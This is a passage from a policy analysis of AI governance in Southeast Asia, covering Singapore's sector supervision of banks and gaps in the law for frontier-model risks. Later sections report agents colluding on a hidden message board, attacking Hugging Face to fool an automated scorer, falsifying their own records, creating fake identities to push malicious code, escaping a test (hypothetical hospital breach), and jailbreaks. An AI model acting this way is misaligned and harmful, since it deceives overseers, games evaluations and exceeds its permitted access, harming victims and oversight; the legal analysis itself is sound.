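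The Philippine bills are the furthest from becoming law. Bills there lapse when a Congress ends, so legislators who had proposed AI rules before July 2025 had to file them again. Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25, one of the broadest in the present Congress, would set up a national AI commission, which would address the complaint that each agency now writes its own rules. Narrower bills deal with deepfakes, where current law protects adults less clearly than children. A deepfake act would be easier to draft and enforce than a general statute, but it would not help a patient whose scan an AI program had misread.

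## Whether existing law and sector supervisors can replace an AI statute

Singapore's government has no immediate plans for a general AI statute, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. The government leaves AI in banks to the financial supervisor and AI in hospitals to the health authorities, and publishes voluntary guidance for everyone else. Because its laws and regulators are among the strongest in the region, Singapore is the best case for governing AI without a statute.

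### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for relying on existing law has four premises:

1. Most of the harms that AI can cause are already unlawful.
2. General rules outlast particular technologies.
3. Supervisors know their own sectors better than a new AI regulator would.
4. Officials can change guidance faster than a parliament can change an act.

The harms AI can cause are largely unlawful already. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) points out that organisations in Singapore must comply with existing law when they deploy AI. A bank that leaks customers' records is therefore in the same legal position whether an employee or a chatbot leaked them. But Singapore has no general act against private businesses discriminating against their customers. If a lender's model learns that people in one neighbourhood tend to repay late and refuses everyone who lives there,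 a reliable borrower who is refused may have no legal claim.

Defenders of existing law can reply that the gap has nothing to do with AI. A human manager could lawfully refuse the same people, so parliament should fix the law for both. That is a good reply, though the model makes fixing the law more urgent, because a vendor may sell the same model to five banks while a prejudiced manager affects one branch. The reply also works for harms that are unlawful but hard to prove, like the Chiang Mai buyer's fire, because an amendment to consumer law could require companies to keep the evidence.

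General rules are also durable to some extent, since data-protection acts written before ChatGPT apply to it. But the Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* argues that countries without AI statutes rely on cybersecurity and data-protection laws not designed for AI, which creates uncertainty. The problem usually comes from a word that seemed general when the law was written, such as "goods" in Thailand's product liability act.

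A legislature can replace an outdated word in a statute, and Singapore's does so quickly. The government introduced its ban on election deepfakes in September 2024, and Parliament passed it five weeks later. The Tech for Good Institute treats this ability to pass narrow acts within weeks as part of the Singapore model. That speed depends on a governing party that has held a large majority since independence. Indonesia's House was far slower with its data-protection bill, so an outdated word may stay in force much longer there.

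Sector knowledge matters because how AI fails depends on how it is used. A bank inspector knows that a lending model trained in good years may misjudge borrowers when unemployment rises. A new AI regulator would have to learn this, as well as how AI fails in hospitals. But a bank inspector may not understand neural networks, and a sector supervisor may also want its industry to adopt AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and supervises the country's banks, insurers and securities firms. The law also tasks it with developing Singapore as a financial centre. In 2026 it announced the opening of an institute meant to speed up the adoption of new financial technology (MAS, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*, 2026). An official who has been encouraging banks to use AI may be reluctant to order a bank to stop using it.

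An AI statute would not necessarily remove this conflict. Vietnam's science ministry supervises AI under a law that also promotes the AI industry. MAS at least has a strong reason to be careful, because it would share the blame if a bank it supervised failed.

The claim that guidance can be updated faster than legislation is strongest for AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore updated its framework for them on 20 May 2026, four months after publishing it. Few parliaments could revise an act so quickly. The usual objection to guidance is that companies can ignore it. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for binding rules in ASEAN and suggests that phased deadlines, like those in the European Union's AI Act, could allow for members' differing capacities.

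Guidance isn't always faster than a statute. MAS began consulting on AI guidelines for financial firms on 13 November 2025, issued them on 7 October 2026, and gave firms until 7 October 2028 to meet all of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI Law a month after that consultation opened. A Hanoi bank whose credit program was already running when the law took effect has until September 2027 to comply, more than a year before Singapore's final deadline. MAS could reply that it can intervene before 2028 if a bank's AI is dangerous, because that power comes from older acts.

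### Frameworks and tests that companies may choose to use

Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 asks companies to match human involvement to the likelihood and severity of harm. A film service can let software recommend films without anyone checking, but a hospital should have a doctor approve a diagnosis. For uses between these two, a person can monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong, as a driver does with a navigation app. The 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine subjects, including incident reporting, security and marking where content came from.

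Under the framework for agents, companies should assess and limit the risks before an agent starts work. They should also make particular people accountable, install technical controls and give users the information they need to act responsibly. For example, a furniture importer that wants an agent to pay its suppliers could let it read invoices but not change suppliers' bank details, and cap each payment at S$500 unless an employee approves more. If the agent misread an invoice for S$400 as one for S$40,000, it would need an employee's approval before paying.

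The employee might approve the payment anyway. Baker McKenzie lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, among the subjects of the May update. An employee who approves 300 payments a day is unlikely to read each invoice, so the importer might do better to send her only the ten most unusual ones.

The government also offers free testing software called AI Verify, which it released as open source in 2023. It combines technical tests with a checklist of a company's procedures. A lender could use it to compare how a model treats different groups. If the model refused 8 percent of creditworthy men and 12 percent of creditworthy women, the test would show the difference. The lender would still have to decide whether four percentage points was acceptable, because AI Verify does not set ethical pass marks. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models,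 for example by trying prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

According to the Tech for Good Institute, such tools turn principles into evidence that can support compliance, procurement and trust. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could ask both for results from the same tests, which would give the suppliers a commercial reason to test. But a company that sells directly to the public can skip the tests or withhold bad results. The institute also considers risks in the models themselves that nobody has yet mapped to be a weak point of Singapore's approach.

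### How guidance becomes effective in a bank

MAS's new guidelines have much more force than these frameworks, although breaching them is not an offence. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Under the guidelines, firms should give their boards clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of AI from other companies, all in proportion to the danger (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*).

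Under its general policy, MAS may consider how well a firm follows guidelines when it assesses the firm's overall risk. That assessment matters to a bank because MAS grants its licence, inspects it and can make it hold more capital. In May 2023, after repeated breakdowns of online services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS raised the bank's additional capital requirement to about S$1.6 billion. In November it barred DBS from buying new businesses or making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months. The breakdowns were not about AI, but MAS could use the same powers against a bank that ran a lending model carelessly.

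Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described MAS's draft guidelines as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, strongly supported MAS's objective of promoting responsible AI. Its support suggests that firms find this kind of supervision tolerable, but does not show that it protects their customers.

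The industry has also written much of the practical advice. A group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked with MAS on a toolkit published in March 2026. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, its handbook uses case studies from the firms to explain how to put AI risk management into practice. Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI. Banks know where their systems fail, so their advice is likely to be usable, but they also have an interest in presenting their existing practices as good ones.

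The advice on agents is less settled. Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS and financial firms were developing these safeguards in July under the BuildFin.ai programme. The guidelines that followed in October cover agents, but Tan reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

### One lending model, from purchase to inspection

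Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to buy a program from a foreign vendor to approve or refuse personal loans of up to S$5,000 without a loan officer. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) makes it fairly clear what the bank should do. It describes good practices that the authority saw when it reviewed selected banks in mid-2024.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank is accountable for AI it uses in its services even if another company developed or operates it. Before signing a contract, the bank should therefore ask how the vendor trained the program and where it performs badly, and require notice of any changes. A large bank can insist on this, but a small insurer buying access to a well-known language model may have to accept the developer's standard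 terms or do without the model.

The bank next has to decide whether the program counts as AI. This can be hard, because some methods, such as logistic regression, a common formula for estimating the chance that a borrower will default, count as both AI and ordinary statistics. Most banks in the review adapted their existing definition of a model. In many of them, the team that controls model risk decides doubtful cases, so that a business unit cannot avoid scrutiny by claiming that its program is not AI.

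The program then goes into an inventory, a central record of the bank's AI. The entry would name the vendor, the version, the people responsible, and the purpose and country for which the bank approved it. The bank's Kuala Lumpur branch needs a separate approval to use the program, because Malaysian borrowers may behave differently. Most banks had special software for their inventories, but a few still used spreadsheets, which Monetary Authority of Singapore officials found more likely to go out of date.

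The bank uses a risk rating to decide how closely to check the program. Banks generally considered the harm a mistake could cause, how complex the system was and how much they relied on it. The loans here are small, but the program makes the final decision on thousands of them, so the bank would probably rate it as high-risk. The bank could lower the rating by having an officer review refusals, if the officer had time to read them.

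Most banks also made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, and some made them build the simple one for comparison. Suppose the vendor's program would approve 280 bad loans in every 10,000, and a formula built by the bank's own staff would approve 300. At an average loss of S$3,000 per bad loan, the program would save S$60,000. If it costs S$100,000 more to license and check, the bank should use the formula, which is also easier to explain to customers.

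If the bank still wants the program, it has to test the program on borrowers like its own. A vendor may have trained it on salaried employees, while many of the bank's applicants drive taxis and earn a different amount each week. For AI with higher risk ratings, the banks in the review had someone independent of the developers check their work before launch. After launch, the banks watched for changes in the data or in the model's performance. A sudden rise in late repayments among taxi drivers, for instance, would be a reason to stop using the program to decide their applications.

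Two years later, MAS inspectors visit and compare the inventory with the software the bank is running. The inventory lists version 2, but the server runs version 3, an update that the vendor installed and nobody has tested. The inspectors have found a serious failure without reading any code, and MAS can tell the bank to send applications back to loan officers until it has tested the update. If the bank delays, MAS can use the powers it used against DBS.

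In banking, Singapore's guidance covers more AI than Vietnam's statute does. MAS's guidelines would also cover a program that only advised an officer or decided only small loans, which Vietnam's list of high-risk systems leaves out.

The inspection does less for the applicants. An applicant whom version 3 wrongly refused has no right under the guidelines to an explanation or compensation, and Singapore's financial disputes centre generally does not review lenders' commercial decisions. She benefits only if the inspection leads the bank to reopen old applications. The 2024 review shows that MAS can get a detailed view of how banks use AI. It reports what banks did well but has no figures on how many customers a bad model harmed or how often MAS made a bank change one.

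### Liu's finding and what follows from it

Han-Wei Liu of Singapore Management University compared Vietnam's AI law, Thailand's draft bill, Malaysia's proposals and Singapore's use of adjacent laws. In his abstract, which appears in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026), he concludes that having an AI act "is not a reliable measure of governance capacity". He argues that countries with extensive laws, technically capable regulators and sufficient institutions may credibly govern AI without one, and keep more flexibility as the technology changes.

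Singapore and Vietnam both provide evidence for the first conclusion. MAS has considerable capacity even though Singapore has no AI act. Vietnam's act was in force for months before companies had a list of high-risk systems or a working portal for their filings. Ranking countries by whether they have an AI act would therefore overrate Vietnam's readiness in spring 2026 and underrate Singapore's.

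Singapore's success does not show that other countries can do without an AI act. It is the only one of Liu's four countries that is not adopting or considering a dedicated act, but it is also a small, rich city-state with a well-funded civil service. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the adjacent-law model from the effect of those advantages. Indonesia and the Philippines also lack an AI act and would be a harder test of the model, but they are not among the four. Liu's wording leaves room for the model to fail elsewhere, since he makes it depend on institutions that many countries don't have.

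Singapore's law is also uneven. Its banking rules are detailed, but a customer harmed by a bank's software has few legal means of her own to challenge it, such as a right against automated decisions. She would have more in the Philippines, but less assurance that anyone had checked the software before the bank used it.

A more useful measure than whether a country has an AI act would be whether a supervisor can find out which AI systems firms run, test one, order a change and check that the firm made it. MAS can probably do all four for a bank. Indonesia's communications ministry ordered a change in Grok's case without much testing.

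Liu also finds that the Vietnamese, Thai and Malaysian instruments combine risk control with building up the abilities of the state and industry. This suggests that a country with weak supervisors could use an act to create an authority, give it a budget and make companies report to it. Singapore's experience doesn't answer this argument for a statute, because MAS already has those things and Singapore has less need of an act to provide them. An act may not be enough by itself, though, as Indonesia's long wait for a data-protection agency shows.

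### Banks in Jakarta, Bangkok and Manila

The Singapore model should transfer most easily in banking, because every country licenses and inspects its banks. Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) published guidance on AI governance for banks in April 2025, well before MAS finished its own. OJK also has binding rules on banks' information technology, so an inspector who finds an untested lending program can cite those rules rather than rely on the guidance. The Bank of Thailand issued AI risk guidelines for financial firms in 2025 and can back them with its powers to license and inspect. The Philippine central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, can apply its general rules on technology risk to AI as it does to other software.

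On paper, these arrangements resemble Singapore's, but the supervisors differ in what they have to cover. OJK oversees about a hundred commercial banks and well over a thousand rural ones. A rural bank in Central Java with forty employees cannot set up an independent team to test a lending program, and OJK cannot closely inspect a thousand such programs. If many rural banks bought their lending programs from the same vendor, it would make more sense to test the vendor's program once and share the results.

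Philippine examiners have faced a different obstacle, because strict bank-secrecy laws have long limited their access to deposit accounts. To learn why a program refused a borrower, an examiner may need to see the deposit records it used. A 2024 act against account scams created an exception for investigating such scams.

There is little public evidence on how well any of these supervisors can examine AI. The number of inspectors who can test a model matters more than total staff or budget, which at central banks also cover work such as printing money and setting interest rates. MAS has an office for financial infrastructure and AI, but its 2024 review is better evidence, because officials went into banks and reported details of what they found. Supervisors in Jakarta, Bangkok and Manila seem not to have published a comparable review. Their inspectors may be asking the same questions in private,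 but banks there have less reason to expect those questions.

All four countries also have lenders outside the bank supervisor's main rules.

| Country | AI guidance for banks | Lenders that other bodies oversee, or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Licensed moneylenders, under a registry in the law ministry |
| Indonesia | OJK guidance, April 2025 | Illegal online lenders |
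| Thailand | Bank of Thailand guidelines, 2025 | Savings cooperatives, under a department of the agriculture ministry |
| Philippines | General technology-risk rules | Lending companies, under the Securities and Exchange Commission |

Indonesia's official task force blocked nearly 3,000 illegal online lenders in 2024. A poor borrower may be more likely to encounter AI at one of these lenders than at a bank. Such a lender can use software to decide whom to lend to and whom to harass for repayment, and OJK, the financial regulator, cannot threaten to revoke its licence because it has none. An AI statute would not deter it much either, and police and app stores can do more by shutting it down.

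Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) write in *Governing Intelligence* that Singapore's collaborative approach may appeal to other governments, but caution that any government adopting it must allow for differences in social and institutional conditions. For Indonesian banking, that could mean starting with the largest banks and the vendors that supply the small ones. Fulcrum considers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand better placed than their neighbours to share AI oversight among existing bodies, such as competition and consumer agencies, because their AI industries are more established and they have ways to coordinate regulators.

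### Where no supervisor holds a licence

MAS's guidelines have force because a bank cannot operate without its licence. Hospitals, airlines and power companies similarly depend on licences. But many businesses that use AI need only an ordinary company registration, so officials have no licence they can threaten to withdraw.

Sector supervision can be uneven even in Singapore, as recruitment shows. An employment agency there needs a licence from the manpower ministry, but a supermarket that uses AI to screen its own job applicants doesn't. The Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in 2025, will fill a gap without an AI statute. It addresses discrimination in general and will protect applicants on grounds such as age and race once it takes effect. But a rejected applicant would still have to suspect the software before she complained, because no supervisor routinely checks it.

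Companion chatbots are a harder case because a company can offer teenagers an AI friend without belonging to any supervised sector. In the Philippines, the health ministry does not license these chatbots, and the education department has no say over what children use at home. If a chatbot encouraged a lonely boy in Manila to stop eating, data-protection law would not easily cover the advice, and consumer law might help his family only after the harm was done. A short act requiring such companies to test their products on conversations about self-harm and report serious incidents would protect him better than guidance addressed to banks.

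Supervision is also limited further down the supply chain. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* warns that ASEAN countries have only begun to consider frameworks for data centres, and that uneven oversight encourages companies to exploit the differences. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no supervisor. It can sell the same model to a bank, a school and a hospital, whose supervisors each see only how the institutions they oversee use it. If the bank finds a dangerous fault, MAS can order it to stop using the model, but MAS does not license the developer and has no general duty to ensure that the school is told.

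## Where existing law falls short on frontier-model risks

A developer that no authority supervises becomes a greater concern as its models become more capable. Governments worry that frontier models could enable large-scale cyberattacks, help people make biological or chemical weapons, or, as agents, act against the intentions of the people running them. The five countries wrote their hacking offences with a human intruder in mind, and they place few legal duties on the company that trained the model.

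### What frontier models have done

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April that year.

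Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of US$168 per run. At that price, an attacker could try to break into a hundred hospitals' networks for less than US$20,000.

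The evidence on weapons is less direct, because researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon to measure how much a model helps. After testing more than 30 models, AISI concluded that they far surpassed experts with doctorates in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Every model it tested was also vulnerable to jailbreaks, techniques that get around safeguards. Making a weapon still takes materials, equipment and practice, so a model that answers difficult questions removes only some of the obstacles.

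The clearest case of agents acting against their operator's intentions occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mistakes in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

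AISI had its own incident that month. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access and could not tell to what extent it believed the situation was a test.

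In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also accessed non-public files on an Australian government health portal, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, ABC News reported that September in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

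### Five questions about the developer

How well a country's law covers these risks depends largely on the answers to five questions:

1. Does the law bind the developer?
2. Does the developer have a duty before it releases a model?
3. Must it disclose test results and incidents?
4. Can an authority stop the system?
5. Does the law reach foreign companies and models that anyone can download?

| Country | Developer bound? | Duty before release? | Tests and incidents disclosed? | Power to stop the system? | Foreign companies and downloadable models? | Main legal sources |
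|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes, for AI activities in Vietnam | Classification of systems; more for those on the high-risk list | Serious incidents; technical files during inspections | Yes | Foreign companies active in Vietnam; models alone are not classified | AI Law; Decree 142/2026; Decision 33/2026 |
| Indonesia | Mainly if it is an electronic system operator | No specific duty to test models | System failures and data breaches, but not tests | Yes, for services offered in Indonesia | Foreign operators; downloadable models fit poorly | Electronic Information and Transactions Law; Government Regulation 71/2019 |
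| Singapore | Only by general law | No | On request in a cybersecurity investigation | Yes, in a serious cyber emergency | Hacking from abroad; no specific rule on downloads | Computer Misuse Act; Cybersecurity Act 2018 |
| Thailand | Only by general law | No | On request during a serious cyber threat | Orders to owners and users of the computers involved | Hacking from abroad that harms Thais; no specific rule on downloads | Computer-Related Crime Act; Cybersecurity Act 2019 |
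| Philippines | Only by general law | No | Personal-data breaches only | No clear power | Hacking from abroad that harms people in the country; no specific rule on downloads | Cybercrime Prevention Act; Data Privacy Act |

Vietnam comes closest to regulating developers. Its decree covers them as well as providers and deployers, according to Morrison Foerster, but only for AI systems in Vietnam. A developer that tests an agent in California could argue that its own activity takes place outside Vietnam, even if the agent then breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Hanoi.

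Vietnam's pre-release duties also do not cover the most dangerous abilities of AI models. The high-risk list has 31 entries on transport, seven on ethnicity and religion, three on education, two each on healthcare and banking, and one on litigation. None of these categories concerns a model's ability to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. A program that allocates landing slots at a large airport can therefore need a conformity assessment even though a general-purpose model that can shut down the airport's network does not.

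None of the five countries requires developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI assesses its models under its own safety framework, which has a "Critical" level for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The announcement was a useful warning for a hospital in Jakarta, but no Indonesian law required it, and a less open company could have withheld the result.

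Investigations of incidents depend on the same goodwill. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI because the company invited them. OpenAI shared over a thousand complete transcripts, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and wrote that it stood by its conclusions, but it also said it worried that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. An authority with a legal right to the transcripts would have less reason to worry.

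Emergency powers are stronger. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets the minister direct any person to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to essential services. Thailand's Cybersecurity Act lets officials order the owner or user of a computer involved in a serious threat to stop using it. Both powers work well when the computer is in the country, but to stop an AI agent running in a foreign data centre, officials would need the developer's cooperation or another government's help. Blocking the developer's chatbot, as Indonesia did with Grok, would stop local customers from using it but would not prevent the agent from reaching a local hospital's systems.

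### Weapons laws and the model's part

All five countries belong to the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons and have criminal laws against making such weapons. Someone in Indonesia who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits much the same crime as someone who learns the method from a book. Officials can also control the chemicals needed, whether or not the person uses AI.

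To convict a developer of helping an attacker who used its model, a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone at the company knew what the attacker was doing or meant to assist. A company with a hundred million users knows little about most of them. If the developer released the model despite warnings that it gave such help, a victim's family could argue negligence, but only after the attack. None of the five countries requires the developer to check beforehand whether its model gives such help.

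Export rules partly address these risks. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the transfer abroad of certain technology and software with military uses, and officials could in principle apply such rules to a specialised model for designing toxins. But these rules usually exempt information already in the public domain, so a developer who posts a model for everyone to download may face fewer restrictions than one who sends it privately to a foreign customer.

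### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once people can download the model's weights, meaning its parameters, they can run it without the company. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused requests to take software apart and analyse it, but that trying again got past the refusal. Monitoring and user limits depend on controlling access, so they do not reliably carry over to downloaded models.

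Regulators cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose a foreign laboratory posts one online, 50,000 people download it within a week, and Thai officials then persuade a court to block the page. The block prevents some new downloads in Thailand but does not affect the 50,000 existing copies.

Hacking-tool offences rarely fill this gap. The Philippine act punishes people who distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. A general-purpose model that writes letters and checks code does not fit that description, though it would fit much better if someone removed its safeguards, trained it on attacks and sold it to criminals. Singapore's equivalent offence also covers programs that can be used for hacking, but only if the supplier intends that use.

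Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release may help more than trying to control the model afterwards. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of biological models for this purpose was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the models further. A law could require such filtering, though none of the five countries' laws clearly does.

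### An agent breaks into a hospital in Manila

Suppose a developer in California tests an unreleased agent on a simulated hospital network. A configuration error leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent gets stuck, finds a real hospital in Manila that uses similar software, and breaks in. It copies 40,000 patient files and alters data that the laboratory's computers need, which stops them from working for nine hours. Nobody at the company told the agent to leave the simulation or was watching when it did. The company discovers the break-in three weeks later.

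The Philippine Cybercrime Prevention Act defines illegal access as access to a computer system "without right" and does not mention intent. Philippine courts often do not require criminal intent for offences outside the penal code, but the accused must still have meant to do the prohibited act. Suppose an engineer starts a test that is meant to run in a simulation, but the AI agent enters a real hospital's system. The engineer did not mean to enter that system, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person.

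In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student in the United States, released a program that spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to cause damage. The engineer in California intended neither, so the intent that supported Morris's conviction is missing.

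Philippine prosecutors have a better chance with the altered laboratory data. The act punishes "intentional or reckless" damage to computer data, so the prosecutor would not have to show that the engineer wanted the damage, only that the engineer knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. In early 2026 the engineer could have replied that hardly anyone had seen an agent behave this way. After the METR and AISI reports, that excuse is much weaker for a developer that leaves a capable agent connected to the internet without live monitoring. The offence would still not cover files the agent copied but did not change.

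Convicting the company would be harder. The act makes a company liable when one of its leaders knowingly commits an offence for its benefit, or when a leader's poor supervision lets someone else working for it commit one for the company's benefit. Both routes require a person to have committed an offence, so if the engineer committed none, the company can argue that it cannot be liable either, however badly it ran the test.

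### The same break-in in Jakarta

The case is harder still under Indonesia's new Criminal Code. Article 332 punishes someone who deliberately and unlawfully accesses another person's computer. It does not cover negligent access, because the Code punishes negligence only where an article expressly provides for it.

Indonesian courts also recognise a weaker form of intent, in which someone foresees a result as possible and accepts it. If the engineer had written in an internal email, "It got out last time, but we need the results by Friday," a prosecutor could argue that she accepted the risk. If she had believed the network was sealed, she would have been careless at most.

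The other three countries have much the same problem. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knowingly caused a computer to perform a function to gain unauthorised access. Vietnam's Penal Code requires deliberate intrusion, and Thai criminal law requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. These rules are reasonable for people, since few would want a nurse jailed for clicking on the wrong link. With AI agents, however, a company can set a destructive process in motion without anyone having the state of mind that the crime requires.

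The engineer's location abroad is a smaller legal obstacle than the intent requirement. Philippine courts can hear a case when the offence harms someone in the country, and Indonesia's electronic-information law covers acts abroad that have effects in Indonesia. Bringing the engineer to court would be harder. The Philippines has an extradition treaty with the United States, but it covers only conduct that is criminal in both countries, and the main American hacking offence also requires intentional access. Indonesia has no extradition treaty with the United States.

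If a criminal had instructed the agent to attack the hospital, prosecutors could easily prove intent, and the main difficulty would be finding him. Hacking law therefore works reasonably well against people who misuse AI, provided the police can catch them, but poorly when agents act on their own.

### What the hospital must do

While prosecutors struggle to find an offender, the hospital has immediate duties under the Philippine Data Privacy Act. It must protect patients' data with reasonable security, and notify the privacy commission and the patients within 72 hours of learning of a breach that is likely to cause them serious harm. The hospital may not learn of this breach for three weeks, because Philippine law does not require the developer to warn a hospital that the developer's agent has attacked it.

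The hospital's own staff could face a clearer criminal risk than the engineer. The act punishes people who negligently give others unauthorised access to personal information. If the hospital's IT manager had ignored urgent security updates for a year, a prosecutor could try to charge him with that offence.

If a laboratory lost control of an AI agent and the agent breached a Jakarta hospital's patient data, the hospital would have three days to notify its patients and the data-protection agency, though it is unclear whether that agency has opened. A 2019 government regulation would also require the hospital to report a serious system failure to the authorities. Indonesia treats health as a vital information-infrastructure sector, and hospitals that officials have designated as vital have further duties. These rules can make hospitals better prepared, but none of them imposes any duty on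 the laboratory.

### Who pays for the damage

Civil liability does not require intent. Article 2176 of the Philippine Civil Code makes people pay for damage they cause through fault or negligence, and Indonesia's Civil Code has similar rules. Indonesia's electronic-information law also lets anyone sue a party whose use of information technology causes a loss.

Suppose the Manila hospital spends 30 million pesos rebuilding its systems and 2 million notifying patients, and loses 8 million in cancelled tests and treatment. The total is 40 million pesos, or roughly US$700,000. That is enough to make a lawsuit in California worth considering, unlike the Chiang Mai buyer's US$6,000 injury.

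The hospital would have to show what a careful developer would have done. AISI's account of its own incident would help, since it lists specific failings: broad internet access, no monitoring designed for the test, and no instruction to the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. A court could reasonably ask why a wealthy developer had not taken the same precautions after AISI published them.

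The evidence may be unreliable or incomplete even if the court orders the company to hand over its records. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own record, though only on a small scale. The data METR received was also missing some of the agents' communications. A developer could honestly produce every log it had and still be unable to explain exactly how its agent got into the hospital.

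Both countries' civil codes contain an older rule that would suit the hospital better. It makes the owner or user of an animal responsible for the damage the animal does, even if it escapes. Owners cannot avoid liability simply by saying that they never told the animal to do what it did. A judge would probably not call an AI agent an animal, but a legislature could easily adopt the same principle for AI agents. The hospital would then not have to prove how the test went wrong, and the developer would have a reason to keep its agents contained.

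### Official responses in Indonesia

Indonesia's government has begun to treat attacks by AI agents as a separate problem. In October 2026 the national cyber agency, BSSN, urged stronger defences because AI was exposing new vulnerabilities (Juwita, 2026, *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities*). At the time, major organisations in other countries were taking websites offline to fix a security problem called PHP2Shell.

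BSSN issued a further advisory on 8 November. The next day the communications ministry sent three letters to users of the government's data centre and cloud, officials in charge of public bodies' web addresses, and all public-sector system operators. *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber* (Almira, 2026) reports that the letters urged recipients to strengthen security, check for vulnerabilities, monitor their networks and prepare for incidents. The letters were appeals rather than orders, and the ministry had not verified the threat that prompted them.

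Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, called attacks using AI agents a new model of attack that Indonesia had to anticipate. He said that protecting digital infrastructure was BSSN's job and that his ministry was waiting for the agency's advice. Almira cites a count of 1.6 million "threat activities" in Indonesia on 9 November, nearly half of them aimed at finance and insurance. Such counts often include many automated probes that achieve nothing, so they are a poor measure of the damage agents are doing.

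Two days after Nezar's remarks, CNN Indonesia reported that the ministry planned to work with BSSN on a regulation covering attacks by AI agents. The planned presidential rules on AI ethics and the national roadmap could also help. Nezar told a conference in August that high-risk applications would need risk assessments from the design stage and disclosures about their models, and that AI affecting the public would need human oversight. He said that once an agent acts, "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit" (Kurniawan, 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*).

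A design-stage assessment would be closer to a pre-release duty than anything in current Indonesian law. It would suit a Jakarta bank that wants an AI agent to move customers' money, but would be hard to apply to a prototype in California not offered to Indonesians. A presidential regulation also cannot create a new crime to fill the gap left by the intent requirement.

The minister, Meutya Hafid, addressed foreign developers more directly in October, when she called for "safety by design" and said that building in safeguards inevitably takes time, though she was not asking for AI itself to slow down (Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026)). She was in effect asking developers to accept delays for careful testing, but no Indonesian rule yet sets how much testing is enough.

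### Official responses in Singapore

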